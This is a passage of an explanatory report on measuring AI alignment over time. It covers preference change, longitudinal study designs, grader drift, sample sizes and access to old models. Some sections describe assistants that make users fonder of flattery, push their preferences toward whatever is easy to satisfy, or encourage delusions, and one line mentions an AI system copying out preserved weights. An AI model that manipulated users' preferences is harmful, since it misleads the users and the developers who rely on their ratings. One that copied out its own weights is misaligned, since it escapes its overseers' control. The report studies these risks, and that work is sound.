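Giving recent feedback more weight also makes a system adapt sooner to preference changes that it caused itself. Son and colleagues assume that preferences change for outside reasons, such as new information or cultural trends. Suppose instead that an assistant has made its users fonder of flattery. Their newest ratings reflect this the most, so giving those ratings more weight will make the next version flatter them more than equal weighting would. In the two-step example, a developer who collected new ratings after the shift would find users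 very satisfied and see no reason to change anything.

People can also lower their expectations without anyone persuading them to. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone whose assistant always handles long documents badly may stop asking for help with them and come to prefer short ones. The measured gap between what the assistant does and what the user wants then disappears, although the assistant hasn't improved.

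### Giving weight to past, present and future selves

As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and anticipated future values. Under this rule, Alice's earlier wish to be healthy still counts when she asks for fast food, but it doesn't automatically override her request. Combining many measurements of a person's preferences is also less sensitive to noise than using only the latest one.

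An assistant can affect which future self the user becomes. Suppose the original and new preferences have equal weight in the two-step example. If both sets count whichever plan the assistant follows, serve is worth (12 + 8)/2 = 10 and shift is worth (4 + 18)/2 = 11, so shift is better. But if the assistant chooses serve, nobody will ever have the new preferences. If only preferences the user actually holds at some point count, serve is worth 12 and shift is still worth 11, so serve is better.

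Neither version stops an assistant from changing the user's preferences. If the new preferences valued shift at 30 instead of 18, shift would be worth 17 and win under both versions. An assistant could therefore justify almost any change by making the user enthusiastic enough about the result. A developer could ignore preferences that the assistant created, but would then need to identify them.

The same problem arises between people. Klassen and colleagues propose that a system could serve different groups at different times when it can't satisfy everyone at once. Their scoring scheme records how well each person has fared so far, selects the moments at which to check, and combines the results into a single score. In their restaurant example, the results are combined by multiplying together the number of times each of five friends has eaten the food they like. If each friend has had their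 choice twice in ten dinners, the score at that point is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If one friend has had their choice six times and the others once each, it is only 6.

This calculation treats each friend at each moment as a separate individual, so it could also divide attention between one person's earlier and later selves. In the two-step example, multiplying the values gives 12 × 8 = 96 for serve and 4 × 18 = 72 for shift. Serve scores higher, although shift has the higher equal-weight average over both sets, because multiplication heavily penalises a plan that leaves one self badly off.

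Multiplication has its own problem with noise, since a single mistaken zero reduces the whole score to zero. It also leaves the assistant with an incentive to influence people's preferences because, as Klassen and colleagues warn, less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy. If the assistant persuaded all five friends to like only pizza, everyone could be satisfied at all ten dinners, and the score would rise from 32 to 100,000.

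### Following what people would endorse on reflection

A developer could also aim at the preferences that people would have after thinking carefully with accurate information. This would exclude careless answers, passing moods and wishes based on factual mistakes. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that inaccurate folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting these beliefs changes what the students want. An assistant that satisfied the students' original wishes would be acting on their inaccurate beliefs.

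Kanwal and Tran include reflective endorsement among five standards for acceptable changes in preferences. It requires that a person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences they end up with, stay below a set limit. On its own, this standard has the same weakness as final reward. In the two-step example, shift meets the standard because a user who has gone through it is delighted with it.

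A developer could require approval from both the user's earlier and later selves, which would block "shift" if the original user knew that "serve" was available. But someone who has not yet had a child may be unable to judge what parenthood would be like, and someone who has had one judges with preferences that parenthood has changed. Reflection is also hard to observe. A developer has to ask people to reflect, or else estimate what they would conclude, and the assistant can influence the answer if people think the question through with it.

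Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (*ProgressGym*, 2024) try something similar for whole societies. They want AI systems to learn how moral views have improved, as with the abolition of slavery, so that the systems don't entrench today's mistakes. They collected texts from the 13th to the 21st century. For each century, they trained two language models on its texts to stand in for the people of that time. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to 5,104 questions.

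Qiu and colleagues' three tests require a system to follow changing values, predict later ones, and interact with a simulated population that it also influences. They compared retraining the system on each century's preferences in turn with training it on a forecast that extends past trends. If 50% of people preferred an answer in one century and 60% did in the next, a straight-line forecast would be 70% for the century after that.

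When both approaches used direct preference optimisation, the more sophisticated forecasting method scored slightly lower than retraining at following values (6.7 against 7.0) and at predicting them (30.1 against 31.7). It did better in the test with mutual influence (39.0 against 36.7). In the same test, forecasting with reinforcement learning from human feedback broke the model's ability to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. They also found that their historical models had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, possibly because these models were built on modern ones.

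The larger problem is deciding which changes were improvements. Qiu and colleagues say that they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, but two of their tests give higher scores for being closer to the values of later centuries, which treats later values as better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is an emerging consensus among philosophers that progress is merely possible, local and non-linear. In the 1920s, more and more American states were adopting laws that allowed compulsory sterilisation, and a system that extended this trend would have recommended more such laws.

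Historical texts can average out the careless answers of individuals, but they over-represent people who could write and publish. The test with mutual influence is a rare attempt to include induced change, but it replaces people with language models that Qiu and colleagues trained further on the AI system's output, so it can't show how strongly real people would respond.

### Accepting only legitimate changes

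The answers so far mostly depend on when someone had a preference or whether they would approve of it. A developer could instead look at how the preference came about. Nora Ammann, who studies how AI could alter human values, calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues cite her work and note that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate.

This answer is attractive because it can distinguish between cases with identical numbers. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want more of them once he became a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers could describe a bored pupil who would want more mathematics once a tutor got her interested in it. Most people would object to the first change and welcome the second. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematical structure alone may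 not be enough to identify the correct objective.

Kanwal and Tran offer four standards besides reflective endorsement. An AI system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments. It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should preserve their ability to choose for themselves later. And it should not move their preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline. For an educational assistant, that baseline might be the effect a human tutor would have.

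The limit on movement is the easiest of these to turn into a measurement, but it has at least two flaws. Kanwal and Tran's formula compares average preferences with and without the system. If the system were equally likely to push someone the same distance in either of two opposite directions, the average would stay the same and the formula would show no influence. The limit also applies to good and bad changes alike. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing people with how they would have developed without intervention is a poor guide in cases such as addiction, discrimination and violence. A smoker who quits with an assistant's help has moved far from that baseline, probably for the better.

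Before using any AI system, someone who grew up with few opportunities may already have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. A rule that protects existing preferences from influence would also protect adaptive ones. But a rule that lets the assistant correct them would give its developer a lot of power to decide what people ought to want.

Anyone applying these standards first has to separate real changes in preferences from noise. In the earlier worked example, only about 61 of 150 apparent changes were real, so a developer who investigated each one would spend most of the time explaining changes that never happened.

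A developer with a comparison group could adjust the alignment target for preference changes that the assistant caused. Suppose interest in some activity rises by 8 points over a year among people randomly assigned to an assistant, and by 3 points among similar people without it. The assistant caused about 5 points of the rise on average. The developer could subtract these from the target, or keep them if the assistant changed people's minds by giving them accurate information. But the averages don't show which individuals the assistant influenced, so this adjustment works better for a model that serves everyone than for one person's assistant.

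Developers will probably have to release systems before anyone settles which preference changes are legitimate. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who writes about how values change while a technology is in use, recommends designs that people can adapt later. An AI assistant, for example, could keep a user's earlier preferences, along with the date and apparent reason for each change, so that the user or developer can restore them. If Alice's record showed that she gave up her diet after her doctor told her she had recovered, the assistant could simply order the fast food. If the record showed that she gave it up after weeks of reassurance from the assistant itself, the assistant would have good reason to remind her of her original request and ask again.

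## How to design a longitudinal study of alignment

A record like Alice's can suggest that an assistant changed someone's mind, but it can't show what she would have wanted without it. To find that out, researchers have to repeatedly measure many people and the systems they use, and compare those people with others who don't use an assistant. *Long-term Measurements* compares three ways of collecting data on long-term use of chatbots: controlled trials, field studies and simulated users.

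### Trials, field studies and simulated users

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to different systems, or to none, and question them at fixed intervals. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the assignment. But trials are less realistic than ordinary use, since people who know that researchers will read their conversations may write differently, and those who dislike the idea won't sign up. Trials also tend to be short. Of the five examples in *Long-term Measurements*, one lasted 12 weeks and the others three or four.

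Field studies follow people who use AI for their own purposes, through diaries or logs of their conversations. They can cover far more people and subjects than a trial. But if users' opinions change over a year, the logs can't show whether the cause was the assistant, an election or a new job.

Logs can also make it look as if people changed when they didn't, unless researchers follow the same accounts over time. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines a platform where people practise for rated competitions. Users who joined after AI tools became widely available practised differently from earlier users. This difference came mainly from a change in who joined, since established users did not move towards the new pattern when ChatGPT came out.

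Simulated users are language models that play people. Researchers can use them for conversations that would be wrong to run with real people, such as months with a chatbot that encourages delusions. However, most simulations cover only a few sessions and become less realistic as they go on. Simulated users also tend to reproduce stereotypes, and they can't reveal risks absent from the models' training data. They are useful for testing whether a system drifts under certain kinds of conversation, but they can't establish that a real person's values would change, because a simulated person changes only as the underlying model predicts.

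Researchers can combine these methods. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines the four-week trial of 981 people described earlier with automated analysis of over 3 million real conversations, a survey of more than 4,000 users, and three months of records from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. The records show how people's use changed in ordinary life, and the trial tests the causes of some outcomes.

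Long and colleagues note from experience with longer studies that new users may be excited about a tool, or believe in it so strongly that they rate it too highly. Users also need time to learn what the tool does, and later they customise it or use it for things its designers never intended. Researchers who end a study after a month could easily mistake any of these effects for a lasting change in what people want.

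Long and colleagues also warn that asking questions more often gives richer data but burdens participants more. In a two-year study with weekly questionnaires, each participant would receive about 104, and few people would answer the last one as carefully as the first. A study of that length needs fewer, well-spaced questionnaires, with automatic logging in between.

### One study of people and systems together

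Suppose researchers want to know how the alignment between an everyday advice assistant and its users changes over two years. They could randomly assign participants to three groups:

- The first group uses an assistant that changes whenever its developer releases an update.
- The second group uses the original version throughout.
- The third group gets no assistant from the researchers.

The first group uses an assistant that receives updates, the second uses an unchanged version, and the third uses no assistant. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of using the assistant, and comparing the first and second shows the effect of the updates. Without the second group, researchers couldn't tell whether people had changed because they used an assistant for two years or because a particular update altered it.

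The researchers measure all participants before first use and again after 1, 3, 6, 12, 18 and 24 months. The early waves show the novelty wearing off, and the later ones cover the period between a few days and two years, for which there is little evidence. Ideally, participants would have used AI very little before the study. Such people are increasingly hard to find and may be unusual, so the researchers might have to accept experienced users and record their previous AI use. The study would then measure the effect of this assistant on people whom other assistants may already have influenced.

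In every wave, participants complete the same questionnaire about their values. They also read 40 situations, such as a friend asking for a loan, and choose which of several replies they would want from an assistant. The wording of these anchor items never changes. A few appear twice in the same session, so researchers can estimate how many differences between waves are mistakes.

The researchers then give the assistants the same 40 situations, with and without each participant's stored memory. If an assistant's reply differs from a participant's choice in 12 of the 40 situations, the alignment gap for that participant is 30%. If the gap is larger with the memory than without it, the memory is making the assistant worse for that participant.

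Anchor items have to stay secret, or a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident. They also become less typical of what people ask, so the researchers should add new situations from recent use in every wave. If the gap grows on the new situations but not on the anchor items, people are probably asking about different things.

The original version also serves as a reference model. The researchers need to keep its weights, system prompt, settings, memory software and tools, because a change to any of them could alter its answers. In every wave, they run this stored copy on the anchor items without any participant's memory. Its scores should vary only by chance, so a larger change means something is wrong with the test setup or the grading. The stored copy also allows the four-way comparison of old and new systems with old and new targets. A model with public weights is the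 safest choice, since nobody can withdraw it halfway through the study.

A log of updates has to record which version produced each reply, as well as any change to the system prompt, memory or tools. The version that produced a reply may not be the one the user selected. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) quotes an OpenAI notice that ChatGPT may switch to another model in the middle of a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. Researchers who relied on the user's selection would attribute some of the most important replies to the wrong model.

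The log should also record when each conversation took place. *Long-term Measurements* gives the example of a user who mentions signs of mental health problems ten times. Ten mentions in a single conversation may be curiosity, but one a week for ten weeks may indicate a greater risk. A study that counted only messages would treat the two cases alike.

To find out whether any effects last, the researchers could ask a randomly chosen half of each assistant group to stop using the assistant after the 18-month wave. If people chose for themselves, those who stopped would probably be the least satisfied or the least attached. If the people who stopped resemble those who never had the assistant at 24 months, the effect was temporary. If they still resemble those who carried on, it lasted at least six months.

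Participants should complete the 18-month wave before they learn who will lose access. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the approaching end may have made people sadder. Losing an assistant may also distress some people, so participants need to consent to that risk at the start.

### Staggered updates as natural experiments

Researchers can sometimes study an update without running a trial, because developers often release updates to some users before others. Suppose an update reaches one region in March and another in June. Between February and May, average satisfaction rises from 50 to 56 in the first region and from 48 to 51 in the second. Whatever raised satisfaction by 3 points in the second region probably affected the first too, so the estimated effect of the update is 6 − 3 = 3 points.

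Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The regions can start at different levels of satisfaction, but the method works only if satisfaction would have changed by about the same amount in both without the update. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether satisfaction moved in parallel before the update. If it did, the assumption is more plausible.

The petition site Change.org introduced an AI writing tool region by region. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses Australia as the comparison for the United States, Great Britain and Canada. The study covers the 65 weeks before the tool was introduced and 11 weeks after, excluding a period when the company was testing the tool on some users. The language of petitions changed significantly, but their outcomes did not improve.

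The same approach works inside a company. In *When Less Is More* (2026), a firm lowered its target for employees' use of an AI assistant from 200 queries to 100, at different times in different branches. The researchers compared branches that had switched with those that switched later or never did. They first checked that the branches that switched and those that never did had similar employees and AI use at the start.

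A developer could make the evidence much stronger by randomly assigning the date each user receives an update. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, prove that with random dates, the standard difference-in-differences method gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the effects. The weights may not be the ones researchers would choose, but researchers no longer have to assume that users updated on different dates would have changed in parallel without the update.

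If switching dates aren't assigned at random, people may choose when to switch, and those who switch early often differ from those who switch later. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compares software developers' output after they adopted AI with their own earlier output, and subtracts the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same. It dates adoption from usage logs because labels on the code could miss AI assistance. The comparison removes fixed differences between people, but it doesn't help if someone adopts AI just as a busy project begins.

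The method also needs people who have not yet received the change. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) lists changes to AI companions that could serve as natural experiments, including Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 and the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. When a change like this reaches nearly everyone within days, researchers can only compare users before and after it, and other events that week may explain any difference.

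People can also receive a change before the study's start date. Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in the United States on 14 May 2024. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) uses the international expansion on 15 August as its main starting date, so some people in its "before" period already had the feature. With the May date, the estimated rise in daily comments on the Reddit communities it studied was 10.1% instead of 12.0%. The conclusion held, but a small effect could disappear.

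A less obvious failure occurs when the effect of an update grows over time. Suppose an update raises people's reliance on an assistant by 2 points at first and by 8 points a few months later. One group gets it before the second wave. The other gets it before the third wave, and its reliance rises by 3 points. Nothing else changes:

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Change from wave 2 to wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
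| Early group | 50 | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Late group | 50 | 50 | 53 | +3 |

If researchers use the early group as the comparison for the late group, they get 3 − 6 = −3, so the update appears to reduce reliance even though it increased reliance in both groups. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) explains how a common statistical method includes such "forbidden comparisons" automatically. Researchers can avoid them by comparing updated groups only with groups that have not yet received the update.

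This restriction makes natural experiments less useful for studying slow changes. If the second region gets the update in June, the comparison ends after three months, even if the effects take longer to develop. An update may also change the model, its memory and its appearance together, and the comparison then shows only their combined effect. Natural experiments are therefore better for detecting an update's early effects on users than for studying how using an assistant for two years affects them.

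### Attrition and repeated questioning

Some participants in any long study will leave or miss sessions, as many did even in the short kidney study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice, and 59.54% of those who completed the first survey were no longer active on the recruitment website by the second. A study that relies on one website can lose most of its sample, so researchers need other ways to contact participants.

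Attrition distorts results more when people leave for reasons related to the research question. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports four waves of interviews about AI in museums, with 23 people in 2023 and 19 by 2026. The only two collection researchers withdrew before the 2025 wave, and one of them had strongly resisted AI. Resistance could therefore seem to weaken in the later interviews even if nobody changed their mind.

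Recruiting more people at the start makes up for those who drop out but doesn't remove this bias. Suppose 40% of the people using an assistant drop out, and their values had moved 0.25 standard deviations further than those of the people who stayed. The average change among those who stayed would then be smaller than the average for the whole group by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect the study described here would be designed to detect.

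Researchers should compare how many people drop out of each group and what kinds of people they are. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete all 12 sessions, while 10% of people without a chatbot did not complete both surveys. The trial reported no significant difference in attrition, but the test's figures fit a comparison of three groups, so it probably covered only the three chatbots. In that case, the test would not show whether different kinds of people dropped out of the group without a chatbot.

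It helps to keep questioning people who stop using the assistant, and researchers should still count them in the original group. Otherwise, the people left in the study at the end will be mostly those whom the assistant suited.

Repeated questions can also change the people who answer them. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* warns that annual interviews may have led participants to pay more attention to AI or to rehearse a story of personal growth. A questionnaire about values could similarly lead people to think harder about what matters to them. They might also remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would hide real changes.

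If every group answers the same questions equally often, most of the effect of repeated questioning cancels out in comparisons between groups, but it still distorts estimates of how fast values change. To measure the effect, researchers could randomly choose a fifth of each group to answer only at the start and the end. If their final answers differ from those of the people who answered in every wave, the repeated questioning probably caused the difference.

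### Changes in meaning and outside events

A question's meaning can change even when its wording stays the same. People who were asked in 2023 whether they trusted AI assistants probably thought of a program that wrote text. Three years later, they might think of one that can also spend their money, so their answers may change because the product changed.

One remedy is to show participants the same written reply in every wave and ask them to rate it. Because the reply doesn't change, a lasting shift in their ratings must come from them. Their values may have changed, the reply may have started to look old-fashioned to them, or they may have become more generous with their ratings. Asking them to choose between two fixed replies removes the effect of generosity, since a generous person still has to pick one.

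Researchers sometimes have to change a measure between waves. *Living with AI Companions* used a broader measure of companion use in its second wave, which captured more but made the results harder to compare with the first. A study can keep its results comparable by using both versions in one wave. If the same people average 60 on the old scale and 66 on the new one, 6 points of any apparent rise come from the change of scale.

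A comparison group reduces the problem of outside events, because an election or a recession affects both people who use the assistant and people who don't. News about AI is harder to control for. A scandal involving the assistant would probably affect its users more than people who had never used it, and this difference would look like an effect of using the assistant.

Starting participants at different times makes it easier to distinguish reactions to news from effects of using the assistant. If a quarter of each group begins every three months, a reaction to news will appear on the same date for everyone, whereas an effect of six months' use will appear on a different date for each quarter. This makes the study nine months longer, but it prevents any single month's news from coinciding with everyone's final wave.

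### AI graders that change

With 3,000 people using assistants, 40 anchor items and six waves after the start, the study would produce up to 720,000 replies that draw on participants' memories. Somebody has to match each reply to one of the listed options. People can't realistically check them all, so most researchers would use an AI grader, which may also change during the study.

Switching graders can shift results by more than any change researchers are looking for. The large gap between grader versions in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* held up in a preregistered test with more papers, where acceptance rates fell by 52 and 53 percentage points. Repeating the test with the same version changed the decision on at most five papers. Researchers who switched graders between waves might have mistaken this gap for a sharp decline in the quality of the science.

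In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested 12 AI graders on 2,377 student essays. All five version changes he examined made grading stricter or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. He corrected most of these shifts using essays that people had already scored. The correction reduced a false decline of 133 points to 0.1, although the graders still disagreed about individual essays. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, and detecting the smallest would have required about 100.

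Subtracting a constant doesn't always correct for a change of grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the grader of a fixed set of proposals, it gave a single score to 93% of them, and 59% of the selected top 30% changed. No correction can recover differences between proposals that the scores no longer show. The paper also disputes the common belief that newer graders are always stricter.

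*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a falling score comes from a change in the system or in the grader. People label a fixed set of answers before monitoring begins, and the current grader rescores some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the system can't affect these answers, so if the grader's level of agreement with the human labels shifts, the grader must have changed.

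Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. In Li's experiments, a standard test repeated after each new observation raised an alarm in 75% of cases where nothing had changed. Li instead treats each observation as a bet that the grader has changed, starting with a stake of 1, and raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%, however often someone checks.

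With several such bets and a correspondingly higher threshold, Li's method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It also correctly attributed the apparent decline to the grader in 110 of 120 runs in which stricter grading instructions had made the system look worse. However, the fixed answers may not resemble the newest ones, so researchers could miss some changes in the grader. When the system and the grader both seem to have changed at about the same time, the method attributes the change to the grader, so researchers still have to check the system afterwards.

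Monitoring of this kind suits a company that has to respond within days. Researchers who can wait until the end can more simply store every reply and grade all the waves together with one version of the grader, in random order and without dates. The grader may still prefer the style of newer replies, so people should check a sample from each wave. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can retire or update models without notice. Sunkavalli, for example, lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through his study. Storing a grader with public weights avoids this problem.

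### How many participants

Small average changes in values take large groups to detect. Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups in how much their values changed. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give a formula for the number of people who must finish in each group:

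n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (2 − 2ρ) / d²

The number 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The difference to be detected is d, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between people's scores in the first and last waves. With d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.7, the formula gives:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.6 / 0.01 ≈ 941

If 40% of participants drop out, each group has to start with 941 / 0.6, or about 1,569 people. The three groups would need about 4,707 people in total.

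The result depends heavily on the correlation. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations from 20 medical trials and found an average of 0.50, not 0.70. The correlation also fell by about 0.003 a month. Values may be more stable than the symptoms of patients in treatment, but researchers should check the correlation in a pilot study before relying on 0.70.

Researchers can reduce the number of participants they need by using analysis of covariance, which predicts each person's final score from their first and compares the groups on what remains. This replaces 2 − 2ρ in the sample-size formula with 1 − ρ².

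| Correlation | Method | Must finish, per group | Must start, with 40% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Change scores | 941 | 1,569 |
| 0.7 | Analysis of covariance | 800 | 1,334 |
| 0.5 | Change scores | 1,568 | 2,614 |
| 0.5 | Analysis of covariance | 1,176 | 1,960 |

*Comparing different ways of calculating sample size for two independent means* (Clifton, Birks and Clifton, 2018) points out that this saving assumes, among other things, that the correlation is the same in both groups. An assistant could break this assumption by moving some users towards independence and others towards security. The group's average might then stay the same even though many people had changed, so researchers should compare the spread of the changes as well as the average.

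The figure of 941 also assumes that people do what the researchers ask, but researchers can't keep participants from using ChatGPT for two years. If 20% of the assistant group stop using the assistant and 30% of the other group start using a similar one, the groups differ in use by 50 percentage points instead of 100. A true effect of 0.1 would then appear as about 0.05. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, so about 3,760 would have to finish in each group.

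### How many test runs

Rare failures of the system require even larger numbers, though of test runs and not of people. If a system fails with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.0001:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000

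In each wave, the researchers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, or 210,000 over seven waves. If one of a wave's 30,000 runs failed, they could exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300.

Running 300 questions 100 times each gives less information than 30,000 independent runs, because a model that handles a question safely once will probably do so again. If the grader misses half of the failures, the researchers need twice as many runs. The result applies only to the kinds of questions they tested.

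The failure rate may have changed between two waves even if neither contained a failure. If it rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 50,000, the second wave would still have about a 55% chance of containing no failures. Such tests can show that the rate stayed below a limit, but measuring how a very low rate changes would take far more runs.

### Choosing the smallest adequate study

A team that can't run the whole study can still use any part of it to answer a narrower question. A test of drift needs at least three waves, because two waves can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. It needs new participants only if alignment is measured against what people currently want.

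A study of value change has to follow the same people over time, but it doesn't need to control which AI system they use. Lasting changes in people's views are rare in the General Social Survey. At that rate, a study of settled views that ran for less than two years would have very few real changes to detect among the measurement errors.

A study needs a comparison group only to test whether AI caused a change. The field has no agreed standard for duration, so the durations in the table are judgements based on that low rate of change and the short length of existing trials.

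| Question | Minimum design | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| Has the system drifted? | The same test items for the system in use and a stored reference copy, in at least three waves, with a record of every update and a grader that stays the same. About 30,000 runs without failure per wave to exclude failure rates above 1 in 10,000. | Six months of ordinary use |
| Have people's values changed? | The same people in at least three waves, with anchor items and some questions repeated within each session. | Two years, and preferably four for settled views |
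| Did the system change people's values? | Random assignment to the system or to a comparison group, with measurements before first use, during use and after it stops. About 941 people finishing per group to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, if the correlation between waves is 0.7. | A year of use and six months of follow-up |

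## The data, access and rules that long studies depend on

No single organisation holds everything that such a study needs. An assistant's developer has the old weights and the only full record of updates. It usually has the conversation logs too, unless another company has built its own product on the model. In most cases, only the users know what happened in their lives, such as whether they left a job after asking for advice.

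Companies can also know little about the people in their logs. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, note that operators often can't tell whether a user is a child or a doctor. If someone uses ChatGPT at work and Gemini at home, each company has a record of only part of that person's AI use.

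### What outsiders can obtain

Public collections contain many conversations but few long histories of one person's use. *ShareChat* (2025) has 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public. Someone who publishes one conversation rarely publishes the rest, so a collection like this can't show how a person's requests changed over a year.

WildChat links conversations to users, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that only 837 of the dataset's roughly 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. WildChat's users also knew that their conversations would be shared, which may have affected what they wrote. They used a separate service that ran on OpenAI's models, not ChatGPT itself. *ShareChat* argues that such a neutral interface removes the product features that shape how people use a chatbot.

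Users can give researchers much longer histories. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 active ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete chat histories, along with data on the models. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), 2,626 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT and Gemini histories for payment. The 300 people in *Bowling with ChatGPT* used their right to a copy of their personal data under EU data protection law.

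Company logs allow better sampling. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used Microsoft's logs of Bing Copilot to sample about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another group with 50 or more. But the logs didn't mark anyone's first conversation, so the researchers treated people as new if they had not used Copilot in the previous three months. Someone who returned after a longer break would have counted as new.

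| Source | People followed | Amount of data | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat's long-term users | 837 | about 125,000 conversations | at least 90 days each |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | 300 | a similar number of conversations | at least 90 days each |
| *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* | 2,626 | over 1.1 million user prompts | July to October 2025 |
| *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | 1,252 | 202,590 conversations | December 2022 to February 2026 |
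| *Adopt ≠ Adapt* | 11,905 | 812,650 conversations | April to September 2024 |

A donated history can save researchers years of waiting, but it supplies only one side of the alignment gap. It contains the assistant's answers from 2023 but no measure of what the user wanted then. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which uses the same donations from the four countries, reports that the accompanying survey recorded age, gender and country. Nobody can go back to 2022 and ask these people what they valued. Researchers who collect histories today could at least add a values questionnaire, which would serve as the first wave of a later study.

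Recruiting active users also leaves out everyone who stopped using ChatGPT before the study began, and these people were probably less satisfied. People who donate their conversations differ from those who don't. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI conversations were more likely to be single than non-donors, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The researchers corrected for these differences with a statistical model of who donates, but such a model can easily miss reasons that the survey didn't ask about.

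Donated conversations don't always show which system produced them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) reuses the Replika and Character.AI conversations that Hwang and colleagues collected, which lack the settings that users or the companies chose. The dataset in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) records the user, session, time and text, but not the model version. Researchers can infer the version by comparing the times with a developer's public release notes, but they will assign some conversations to the wrong version if an update reaches users gradually.

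The scarcest data are those that connect conversations to what happened in people's lives. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses conversations from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The researchers also interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts matched the logs. But because everyone in the study reported harm, the study can't show how often similar conversations do no harm.

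Developers' own reports cover far more conversations, but they choose the questions and publish only summaries. For example, outsiders can't use Anthropic's logs to find out whether the same users became more dependent over time, a question Sharma and colleagues left open.

### Keeping old models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledges that retiring models restricts research on them, but says it can't keep them all available because the cost of offering models to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number.

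Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but some people can still use it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and that others can apply for API access. Anthropic intends to grant this access liberally, but makes no such promise for other models.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the company's 2025 promise "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" but said that practical access to old models was still missing. For researchers, access matters more than preservation, because they can't run weights that stay in a company's archive. Even with access, the weights wouldn't reproduce the old product without its original system prompt, memory software and tools.

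Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and stores the transcripts. A fixed set of test questions would be more useful for measuring change. A developer could run thousands of them on the complete product shortly before retirement and publish the answers. This would be much cheaper than keeping the model available, but researchers could compare old and new versions only on those questions. An outside body would also have to keep the questions secret.

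Preserving weights can also be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical model with dangerous abilities, such as building biological weapons, that its developer has to shut down quickly. Keeping its weights might be reckless because somebody could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. This risk is a good reason to exempt such models from the promise, but a weak reason to delete ordinary assistants that millions of people have already used.

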